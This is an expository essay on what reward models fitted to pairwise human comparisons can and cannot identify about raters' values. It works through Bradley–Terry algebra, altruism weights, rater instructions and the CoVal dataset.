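# Identifying Rater Values in Reward Learning from Human Comparisons

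## How a reward model infers values from comparisons

Reward learning from human comparisons turns people's choices into a numerical score that a computer can maximise. A person, called a rater, sees two options, such as two answers to the same question, and picks one. After many such choices, a developer fits a function, called the reward model, that gives every option a score, with higher scores for the options raters tend to pick. The method is best known for its use in language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the statistics behind it date back to at least 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of paired comparisons.

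Developers use a reward model to predict choices. They also tend to treat it as a description of what people value, which requires assumptions that prediction does not. For example, a rater may favour plain answers because she likes them or because she thinks other readers need them. Because the reward model is trained only on choices, it cannot distinguish these motives when they produce the same choices.

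### From a pair of options to a trained system

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Scoring each answer separately is harder because every rater would have to use the scale in the same way.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. A language model already trained on examples of good answers produces two responses to a prompt, and a rater marks the one she prefers. The developer fits a reward model to a large set of these labels. The reward model is often the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far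 from where it started. The paper's own method skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, but it assumes the same model of choice, so it still has an implicit reward function.

Very little of the rater's judgment remains after labelling. Some interfaces collect graded answers (Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Raters also work from written instructions, which companies rarely publish. The grades and instructions affect the reward model only through which response is labelled "chosen" in each comparison.

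### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from winners to scores, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual one:

P(x chosen over y) = σ(β[U(x) − U(y)])

Here U(x) is the value the rater places on option x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β is choice consistency, or how reliably the rater picks the option she values more. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, her probability of picking the one she values more approaches 1. Many papers use the inverse, 1/β, and call it temperature.

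Suppose U(x) = 6.0, U(y) = 5.4 and β = 1. The probability that the rater picks x is then 1/(1 + e^(−β(U(x) − U(y)))) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. With the same two values, the probability is about 0.86 if β = 3 and about 0.53 if β = 0.2.

The values have to come from somewhere, and the simplest assumption is a weighted sum of the option's attributes:

U(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The θs are the rater's private weights, which measure how much she values each attribute for her own sake. For example, plainness and completeness might each be scored from 0 to 10, with weights 0.6 and 0.3. Answer x has plainness 8 and completeness 4, so U(x) = 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.0. Answer y has plainness 5 and completeness 8, so U(y) = 3.0 + 2.4 = 5.4. The ratio of two weights is a tradeoff weight. Here it is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the rater would give up two points of completeness for one more point of plainness.

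Reward models for language rarely use an explicit list of features. A neural network takes in the text and outputs one number, which Lambert points out must reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface she used. The linear form is a simplification, but it gives each weight a meaning that people can dispute.

To fit the model, the developer works backwards from the observed choices to the scores that make them most probable, by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression (the textbook method for yes-or-no outcomes) applied to reward differences. For example, if the rater picks x over y 64.6% of the time, the log of the odds is log(0.646/0.354), or about 0.6. Answer x is 3 points plainer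 and 4 points less complete, so the fitted weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy 3w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.6. A second pair differs only by one point of completeness, and she picks the more complete answer 57.4% of the time, which gives w₂ = 0.3. Then w₁ = 0.6, and the ratio w₁/w₂ recovers the tradeoff weight of 2.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

That recovery worked because the two pairs supplied enough equations and β happened to be 1, neither of which is guaranteed. A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Non-identifiability differs from having too little data because a larger sample of the same kind would not solve it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the defining challenge of economics, where it means determining whether data can distinguish the true model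 from alternatives that would look the same.

Raw scores fail the test because adding 100 to both U(x) and U(y) leaves the difference at 0.6 and the probability at 65%. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same choice probabilities and, after reinforcement learning, produce the same trained model. A score of 7 for a poem and 4 for an answer about taxes therefore does not mean that raters liked the poem more.

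Developers handle this by adopting a convention, such as making the scores average zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, states that one such constraint is enough provided the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every pair of options. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the point to RLHF, where scores are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons. If raters never compared a poem with tax advice, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, the relative scores of the two come from something other than the raters' comparisons.

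The size of the weights is not identifiable either. With linear attributes, the choice probability depends on β(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂ + …), where d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between the two options, so β and the weights enter only as a product. A rater with weights 0.6 and 0.3 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with weights 1.2 and 0.6 and β = 0.5, and the fitted weights are βθ for both. The second rater may care twice as much and choose half as consistently, but comparisons can't show this unless something other than the choices fixes β or the size of the weights. The tradeoff weight is still identifiable because β cancels in the ratio.

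*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Fitted weights of 0.6 and 0.3 then become 2/3 and 1/3, with β = 0.9. This is a valid choice of units, but it assumes that everyone's weights have the same total, so it cannot be used to tell whether one rater cares more strongly than another.

The same paper requires that the pairs' attribute differences point in enough independent directions. Suppose every pair in the dataset traded 3 points of plainness against 4 of completeness. The developer would learn only that 3w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.6. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 satisfy this equation, but so do 0.2 and 0, which would describe a rater who doesn't care about completeness. The developer can at least fix this problem by showing raters pairs with different trade-offs.

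### When the remaining ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly how much comparison data from idealised raters leave undetermined about the reward function. An agent moves through an environment step by step, with a reward at each step. Raters compare whole sequences of steps ("trajectories") by total reward, with later rewards discounted. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule with β fixed in advance, and there are infinitely many comparisons. Reward functions that would generate the same data form a class, and a learning algorithm may end up at any member of it.

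If raters can compare any fragments of behaviour, including a single step against nothing at all, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. The comparison with nothing fixes the additive constant. If raters see only complete trajectories from the starting point, the data determine somewhat less. Raters would make the same choices if we added reward for entering a state and subtracted it for leaving, provided these changes cancel along the route and shift every trajectory's total by the same amount. The data also don't determine the reward of steps the agent can never reach.

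More surprisingly, the choices of a rater who never makes mistakes contain less information than those of a noisy rater. A flawless rater always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the data give only an order. A Bradley–Terry rater errs more often when the options are close, so her error rate measures the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. It also requires knowing β, without which the scale becomes ambiguous again, for the reason given above.

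Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for the task. Bradley–Terry comparisons are enough to find the best policy (the best rule for how to act) in the environment where the comparisons were made. A ranking alone can be insufficient even there if outcomes involve chance. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 10 rank three outcomes in the same order as scores of 0, 9 and 10. But a 50/50 gamble between the worst and best outcomes, worth 5 on average, is better than the middle outcome under the first set of scores and worse under the second.

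When training a language model, adding the same constant to every score is harmless, but changing the scale can affect the result. Doubling every score without changing the drift penalty moves the trained model further from its starting point, though a developer can offset this by doubling the penalty too.

Using the learned reward in a new setting is riskier, because where the comparisons don't constrain the reward, it depends on the learning algorithm's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this can happen. The researchers trained reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings and changed only the underlying language model, using either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama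 versions gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. More data narrowed the gap, but the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then. The experiments show that reward models trained on the same raters' comparisons can still rank values differently, but they don't prove that the values are unidentifiable, because they used finite datasets and one-word answers.

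The assumed choice rule may also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem for demonstrations, where the learner watches someone act, and its theorems do not automatically carry over to comparisons. If the demonstrator follows the analogous noisy rule, a learner who assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. No other error about the noise preserves the full ranking. To find just the best policy, it is enough that the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. A mistake about β can therefore leave the choice of policy unchanged but invalidate estimates of how strongly a person cares.

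### Predicting choices and explaining them

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. This holds even when no scores fit exactly. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the developer gets valid-looking scores that miss every preference in the data.

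Even when the model fits, it recovers only a set of choice probabilities, which is enough for many purposes. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction in their own field between imitating a person, where it matters little whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, and understanding that person, where it matters a great deal.

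Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, both have β = 1 and a private weight of 0.3 on completeness. Ana's private weight on plainness is 0.6. Ben's is only 0.2, but he adds another 0.4 because he believes other readers need plain answers. They have the same choice probabilities on every pair and therefore the same fitted weights, so a reward model fitted to either rater predicts both equally well. No number of additional comparisons of this kind would distinguish them. When they choose between answers that nobody else will read, Ana still picks x over y 65% of the time. For Ben, the difference in value is now 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, so he picks x only 35% of the time.

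## How concern for others is recorded as tradeoff weights

Ben's extra weight of 0.4 on plainness came from his belief that other readers need plain answers. The size of such an extra weight depends on both how much those readers value plainness and how much Ben cares about them, and comparisons can't be used to separate the two. A developer who reads the fitted weights as the rater's own tastes can therefore get those tastes badly wrong.

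### A rater who chooses partly for other people

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews economic models of "social preferences", in which a person's utility depends on other people's payoffs as well as her own. The simplest evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about her own payoff would keep everything, but many people give, and the amounts cluster at zero and at half the total. These experiments involve money and strangers, so they don't measure how much raters care about the readers of a chatbot's answers, but they make it unwise to assume that raters don't care at all.

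*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a simple tradeoff weight for simulated agents that play games together. Each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. The weight λ is the agent's altruism level, an idea taken from a scale that Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966. At λ = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, at λ = 1 it gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and below zero it will give up some of its own reward to make others worse off.

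For a rater who compares responses, the same idea gives

U(x) = (θ_rater + λθ_audience) · x

Here x lists the response's attributes, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its attribute and adding the results. The audience is everyone the rater thinks the response affects, other than herself. Following Villin and Dimitrakakis, the model assumes that the rater knows what the audience values and that her λ is the same whoever the audience is.

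The two sets of weights add together because the rater and her audience read the same response. In a dictator game, money for oneself and money for the other player are separate quantities, so each can have its own weight. A response has only one level of plainness, so a single coefficient combines the rater's own liking for plain language with her concern for readers who need it.

Suppose a rater called Carla judges responses by technical depth and plain language, in that order. Her private weights are (2, 0.5). The readers are beginners with weights (0.5, 2), and her altruism level is 0.5. Her choices then follow these weights:

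- technical depth: 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25
- plain language: 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

A reward model fitted to unlimited Bradley–Terry choices recovers β(θ_rater + λθ_audience), which is (2.25, 1.5) when β = 1. When Carla reads for herself, she would give up 4 points of plain language for one more point of depth. Under the fitted weights, one more point of depth is worth 1.5 points of plain language.

Dan doesn't care about the audience at all, so his λ is 0. His private weights are (2.25, 1.5). Response A has depth 3 and plain language 1, while response B has depth 2 and plain language 3. With Dan's weights, A is worth 8.25 and B is worth 9, so Dan and Carla both choose A with probability σ(−0.75), or 32%.

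### Why more comparisons do not help

Carla and Dan also have the same choice probabilities for every other pair, because these probabilities depend on the weights only through the sum θ_rater + λθ_audience, which is the same for both raters. Comparisons with different trade-offs between depth and plainness determine the sum's two components, 2.25 and 1.5, and further comparisons can't determine anything more. Even when β is known, the model has five unknowns (two private weights, two audience weights and λ), and the data supply only two equations.

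Suppose the developer also surveys the beginners and learns that their weights are exactly (0.5, 2). This still leaves one unknown too many. Carla's private weights must be (2.25 − 0.5λ, 1.5 − 2λ), and each value of λ gives a different answer:

| Altruism level λ | Private weights (depth, plain language) | Own tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 1 to 1 |
| 0 | (2.25, 1.5) | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.25 | (2.125, 1) | 2.125 to 1 |
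| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 4 to 1 |
| 0.75 | (1.875, 0) | no value on plain language |

All five rows fit any set of comparisons equally well. The top row describes someone who likes plain language a good deal but is glad when beginners don't get it. The table illustrates Villin and Dimitrakakis's warning that the same behaviour "could stem from a desire to help, harm, or manipulate others".

The developer can narrow the range by also assuming that Carla bears the beginners no ill will and doesn't dislike plain language. λ must then lie between 0 and 0.75, which makes her own tradeoff at least 1.5 to 1. The developer knows the direction of the error but has no upper limit on its size.

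The usual quality checks won't reveal the problem. Developers test a reward model on comparisons held out of training, but those normally come from the same raters with the same audience in mind, so a model that mistakes Carla for Dan still predicts them perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which current evaluation procedures can miss a systematic shift in raters' judgements if sustained psychological strain causes one.

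Removing unreliable raters doesn't help either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't express a real preference. When they filtered out inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But Carla would pass this filter as easily as Dan, because her choices are exactly as consistent as his. Her choices also express a real preference about what happens, and the mistake is treating it as what she wants for herself.

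### Ratios remove noise but keep altruism

Dividing one fitted weight by the other still removes β, but the altruism level survives the division:

w₁/w₂ = β(θ_rater,1 + λθ_audience,1) / β(θ_rater,2 + λθ_audience,2)

λ multiplies only the audience's weights, so in general it doesn't cancel.

When λ and all the weights are positive, the fitted tradeoff is a weighted average of the rater's own tradeoff and the audience's. Carla's own tradeoff is 4 and the beginners' is 0.25. The fitted weight on plain language is 1.5, of which 0.5 (one third) comes from Carla's own taste and 1 (two thirds) comes from her concern for the beginners. Using these shares as the averaging weights gives a fitted tradeoff of ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 0.25 = 1.5.

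A little altruism can therefore distort the tradeoff a lot. Carla counts the beginners' interests half as much as her own, yet those interests account for two thirds of the average because the beginners care strongly about an attribute she hardly values. Even with λ = 0.1, the fitted weights would be (2.05, 0.7) and the tradeoff would drop from 4 to about 2.9.

The ratio gives Carla's own tradeoff only if her audience has the same one. Suppose her readers are experts whose weights are also (2, 0.5). Her choices then follow the weights (3, 0.75), and the ratio is 4, the same as her own. Her concern for the readers only makes the weights 1.5 times as large as her private ones. A self-interested rater with Carla's tastes and β = 1.5 would choose in exactly the same way, so altruism toward a like-minded audience looks like greater choice consistency.

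### What happens when the audience changes

The difference between Carla and Dan affects which response they pick when the readers are experts instead of beginners. Carla's weights move from (2.25, 1.5) to (3, 0.75), while Dan's stay at (2.25, 1.5) because he never took the readers into account. Response A is one point deeper than B and two points less plain, so Carla now values A more than B by 3 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. She picks A 82% of the time, up from 32%, while Dan still picks it 32% of the time.

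A developer with only the first set of comparisons can't tell which of these will happen. In general, the weights for a new audience are

new fitted weights = old fitted weights + βλ(θ_new audience − θ_old audience)

Suppose the developer knows β and has measured exactly what beginners and experts value. The formula gives a difference in value of −0.75 + 4.5λ between responses A and B. If λ can be anything from 0 to 0.75, the probability of choosing A can be anything from 32% to 93%, so even perfect knowledge of the old choices and of both audiences barely narrows down the new choice. The developer also needs to know how Carla's choices change when someone else is affected, which is why designs that recover λ vary the audience.

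Economists have the same difficulty predicting the effects of an untried policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. To assess its impact, an analyst has to know investors' preferences for trading, even with a complete description of how they trade today. A new audience also changes the conditions, and raters with the same record may respond to it in different ways.

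Datasets often don't record which audience a rater had in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it would beat the others. If Carla pictures beginners half the time and experts the other half, she picks A over B in (32% + 82%)/2, or about 57%, of the comparisons. The data on this pair then show a mild preference for A, even though she leans towards B for beginners and strongly towards A for experts.

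### When the misreading is harmless and when it does damage

Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless if it doesn't affect the result for the task. Carla and Dan produce the same data, so the ambiguity between them is harmless if the task needs only the sum of the two sets of weights, but not if it needs each set separately.

A developer building a tool that explains things to beginners may want responses that raters such as Carla would approve of for beginners. Only the sum matters for this purpose, so the developer loses nothing by mistaking her motives for Dan's, since the scores and the trained system would be the same. Her altruism also improves the product, because without it she would choose A 73% of the time, although beginners value B more by 3.5 points.

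If the developer reuses the reward model in a tool for experts, it will still score B above A, because it has recorded a judgement about what beginners need as a general preference for plain language. Carla would choose A for experts 82% of the time, and the experts' own weights also favour A.

A personalised assistant that writes only for Carla should use her private weights, (2, 0.5). If it uses the fitted weights, it gives her B, even though A is worth 1 point more to her on her private weights and she picks A 73% of the time when nobody else is affected. An assistant that uses fitted weights may therefore serve a rater worse if she gave more consideration to other people while labelling.

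Carla gains 1 point from A, and the beginners lose 3.5. The fitted weights count the beginners' loss at half, which puts A 0.75 points below B (1 − 0.5 × 3.5 = −0.75). A developer might wrongly report this as a loss to Carla, but the figure is neither her welfare nor the total. Adding such figures across people who care about one another also counts some interests twice. Rawat makes the general point that preference optimisation is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning an account of what in the person produced the choices.

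Experiments provide some evidence of damage, but only from simulated agents whose actions the learner observed directly. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef's private reward came from cooking, another's from delivering dishes, and the third's from both. Their altruism levels lay between −0.25 and 0, so some would accept a small loss to hinder a colleague. The researchers estimated the chefs' rewards from their behaviour, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that could be given any level of altruism towards the other.

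When the partner relied on estimates that an existing method had made from observations of only one pair of chefs, increasing its intended altruism didn't make the remaining chef better off, and in some cases made things worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to the method's failure to separate the chefs' private rewards from their feelings about each other. Even a highly altruistic partner can do harm if its estimate of what the other person wants is wrong.

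### Reading private taste as concern for others

A developer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that all raters choose with users in mind, perhaps because the instructions asked them to. Suppose the developer sets λ = 0.5 for everyone and subtracts half of the beginners' weights from each rater's fitted weights. This gives (2, 0.5) for both Carla and Dan, which is correct for Carla, but Dan's real weights are (2.25, 1.5). Dan's personal assistant then offers him A, which he would choose only 32% of the time. The developer also expects him to switch to A when the audience becomes expert, and he doesn't. The comparisons favour neither λ = 0 nor λ = 0.5, so the developer can't tell from them that the first is wrong for Carla and the second is wrong for Dan.

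A rater who means to help can still record her own taste. If Carla wrongly assumes that beginners value what she values, her choices follow (2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, 0.5) = (3, 0.75). A developer who rightly believes that she is trying to help might conclude that beginners want depth weighted four times as heavily as plain language, when they want the reverse.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies a version of this projection in simulated agents that gather apples. Each agent judges another's situation by the reward it would receive there itself. When agents value apples differently, this method can't recover another agent's true reward, because each agent applies its own value for apples to everyone. The paper reports that self-reference can still be useful to the agents, but this doesn't show that their behaviour contains accurate information about what others want.

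Choices that benefit someone else may have little to do with concern for that person's welfare. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game by John List in which the dictator started with $10, the recipient started with $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, most commonly $2.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. The peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. The new option doesn't change what either player receives from a gift of $2.50, so a fixed λ can't explain why fewer people gave it. Capraro and colleagues conclude that preferences over payoffs alone can't explain such results, and that people also care about doing what they think is right.

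*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how people choose payoffs for themselves and others, and it separates a general wish to raise another person's payoff from a response to that person being worse off. The paper argues that people with strong self-interest and little general altruism still tend to raise others' payoffs, motivated by a concrete gap they can close. A single λ fitted to their choices would overstate how much they would do for someone already doing well.

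### How close published work comes to this problem

The derivation combines three standard parts: a weighted sum of attributes, an altruism weight on other people's utility, and the Bradley–Terry choice rule. No paper appears to apply all three together to people who compare language-model responses, though the literature is large and one may exist. Villin and Dimitrakakis use the most similar mathematics, but they study agents acting in games.

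For language-model raters, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes closest to stating this point, though only in words. It separates welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social considerations. Elicited preferences, the ones an alignment method collects, may match neither. For instance, most users might say they would personally enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Their answers could be a good guide to their immediate welfare but a poor guide to whether they think such a model should exist.

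The paper also observes that raters in RLHF typically judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than report what they would like as end users. If so, there is no reason to expect the fitted weights to be the raters' private weights. The algebra shows what the fitted weights contain under one simple model of motivation, and how far the resulting tradeoff can be from the rater's own.

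What the developer wants from raters determines whether the private part or the audience's part is useful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two ways raters can provide evidence about a community's beliefs. They may be good at detecting what others believe, or they may belong to a representative sample of the community. Carla's fitted weights are (2.25, 1.5) in either role. If her job is to detect what beginners need, her own liking for depth contaminates the data. If she is there as a member of a representative sample, the developer wants to measure that liking, and her concern for the beginners contaminates the data instead.

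## Whose interests a rater is asked to judge by

Whether Carla's concern for beginners should affect her label depends on the question the developer asked. That concern distorts the label if she was asked which response she would like to receive, but leaving it out distorts the label if she was asked which response is better for everyone who reads it. The stored label doesn't include the question, so anyone interpreting it also needs the instructions.

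### Four questions about one pair of responses

Developers and researchers put at least four different questions to raters.

- **Which do you prefer?** In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers and selected the one they would prefer to receive.
- **Which serves this user?** *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gave six annotators a description of a person, a coding prompt and two responses, and told them to judge which response better served that person.
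- **Which is better for everyone affected?** Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released a dataset of contested prompts with four responses each. Raters ranked the responses twice, once by their own values and preferences and once by what would be best for the world.
- **Which fits the written rules?** OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's public document on model behaviour as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

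Carla would need different weights for each question. Response A is one point deeper than response B and two points less plain, and the readers are beginners. If she follows each question literally, with β = 1, she chooses as follows:

| Question | Weights (depth, plain language) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you prefer to receive? | (2, 0.5): her own | 73% |
| Which serves this beginner? | (0.5, 2): the beginner's | 3% |
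| Which is better for everyone affected? | (2.5, 2.5): hers plus the beginners' | 8% |
| Which fits the written rules? | (1, 1): if the rules weigh both equally | 27% |

Her altruism level, λ = 0.5, doesn't appear in any row. The question about her own preference sets λ to 0, and the question about everyone affected sets it to 1. The other two questions leave out her own weights. A rater's own λ affects her labels only when the question lets her decide how much other people count, or when she doesn't answer it as asked.

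The question "Which do you prefer?" can mean "Which would you like to receive?" or "Which would you like the system to give people?" When Carla reads it the second way, she again takes beginners into account, as she usually does, and picks A only 32% of the time.

### When altruism is signal and when it is error

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He asks why a developer should consider a rater's judgement at all. He doesn't focus on altruism, but each role implies a different treatment of λ.

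Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. The target therefore includes the designers' concern for others, and a rater's own concern for others causes an error whenever it moves her label away from the one the designers would give. If the designers want to follow someone else's view, such as the community's idea of harm, Coyne argues that they should choose raters for their ability to track that view.

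When a rater's label is used as evidence, it helps establish some fact. If the question is whether a medication dosage is correct, her altruism is irrelevant, and it causes an error if it leads her to mark a comforting falsehood as true. The fact can also be about what a community believes or prefers. A developer who wants to know how people like to be spoken to should treat raters' concern for others as a source of error. But a developer who wants to know what a community finds offensive should probably include that concern, because people can object to a remark on someone else's behalf.

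If raters have authority, their judgments count whether or not they are right. Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature", a random, representative group whose decisions give the developer a reason to act. On this view, a rater's altruism is part of the signal, because a legislator who votes for something that benefits other people is doing her job. A developer who removed the altruistic part of a rater's judgment would be overruling the rater. The same applies to selfish judgments, within whatever limits the role sets.

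This role is hard to claim for an ordinary pool of raters. Coyne thinks the company must both select raters representatively and consent to their authority, and he notes that this consent is seldom explicit. He also argues that authority and extension can't be combined, because removing raters who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. For example, a company that dropped raters because they cared more about strangers than its designers do could not present the remaining raters' labels as the public's decision.

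Agreement between raters is a common quality check, and it is reasonable when they are all estimating the same fact. Coyne advises against using it when raters represent a population, since people who differ in how much they care about others ought to disagree.

### What published instructions ask for

The instructions for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022, show how several questions can become mixed. Coyne reports that the researchers said "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. This is extension, but the instructions also told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could read these words as company policy, her own standards or the community's.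 If raters read them differently, the dataset mixes answers to different questions. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters often disagree.

Other teams made different choices in the same year. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and said they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". DeepMind's team asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Coyne classifies both as evidence, but Anthropic's approach leaves much more room for a rater's own λ. She can decide for herself whether "harmless" covers people outside the conversation, whereas she has much less discretion over whether a response contains financial advice.

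Even a single familiar word can lead raters to answer different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply her own reading consistently, so repeating the task won't reveal the difference. The developer might personalise the model if raters disagree because their values differ, but should rewrite the question if they disagree because they understood it differently.

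The 2026 studies are more specific about whose interests count. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants what they would prefer to receive and deliberately avoided presenting greater personalisation as desirable. *From Feelings to Metrics* named the person to be served and told annotators that correctness was not the criterion. These instructions come from research studies, so they don't show what large developers now tell their raters.

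Naming the beneficiary also doesn't ensure that raters judge by values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons users gave for their preferences. Only 11.4% of the feedback attributed the choice to agreement with the user's values. Even when two responses expressed substantially different values, users sometimes chose between them based on helpfulness, factual accuracy or style. People don't write down every reason, so 11.4% may understate the influence of values, but answers to an open preference question clearly reflect many other considerations too.

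### Who sets the weight of harm to others

Helpfulness mostly concerns the person who asked, while harm can fall on people who never see the response. In one CoVal prompt, a user wants to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. Detailed instructions would give the user what he wants but put the child at risk. Any label that compares such a response with a refusal depends on how much weight someone decides to give the user's wishes relative to the risk to the child.

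With InstructGPT, the researchers could set whose interests raters judged by through their instructions and their answers in the chat room. Anthropic's 2022 approach left much of that decision to the workers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A rater might reasonably put accuracy first, or referral to a doctor, or calming the user, and each priority favours a different response. The label doesn't record which priority decided the rater's choice.

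Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets and concluded that raters had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce how people prioritise principles. A reward model may therefore learn a weight for harm that its developer never chose.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants ranked responses according to their own preferences, and OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec. OpenAI says it designed the study to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider social effects such as targeted political persuasion at scale. Its internal reviewers considered those risks afterwards. Under this design, harm to strangers could be counted twice if a participant had already allowed for it in her ranking. If she had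 ignored it, her ranking would leave it out and only the reviewers could include it.

Raters can also treat harm as a limit instead of weighing it against other considerations. CoVal's raters could flag a response as unacceptable separately from ranking it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the flags and rankings from 319 CoVal prompts to study which responses a society should block. It notes that a rater may rank a response she disapproves of above one she accepts. One rater flagged a response about immigrants and jobs as unacceptable, then ranked it first both personally and for the world. This may have been a slip, but a reward model fitted only to the rankings would learn that the response was the rater's favourite and nothing about the objection.

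Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. Raters might give evidence on factual accuracy, for example, and exercise authority on political controversy. This would make each label easier to interpret, but Coyne acknowledges that it would not settle how much accuracy or harmlessness should count against helpfulness when the developer combines the scores. He suggests asking which of the three roles should govern that decision too. In one of his sample questions, he gives the decision to the raters by asking how they would weigh helpfulness and harmfulness as representatives of the community.

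*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing individual preferences with standards negotiated by everyone with a stake, for each role an AI system plays, such as general-purpose assistant. Raters could then judge whether a response meets the agreed standard, so their private altruism would matter in the negotiation but not in the labelling.

### Asking the same raters both questions

CoVal comes closest to an experiment on personal and public framing with language-model responses. The released data contain 18,384 assessments by 1,012 raters, and each assessment includes a personal ranking and a world ranking of the same four responses. No published analysis appears to report how far the two rankings differ across the whole dataset.

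On one prompt, about whether people should stop eating beef, fourteen raters ranked four responses twice, once for the personal question and once for the world question. Eight raters gave the same ranking both times. Each ranking implies six pairwise comparisons, or 84 per question. Six of the 84 reversed between the two questions, and five of those came from one rater, who personally preferred a defence of beef as cultural heritage but chose a neutral list of considerations for the world. Another eight comparisons changed between a preference and a tie.

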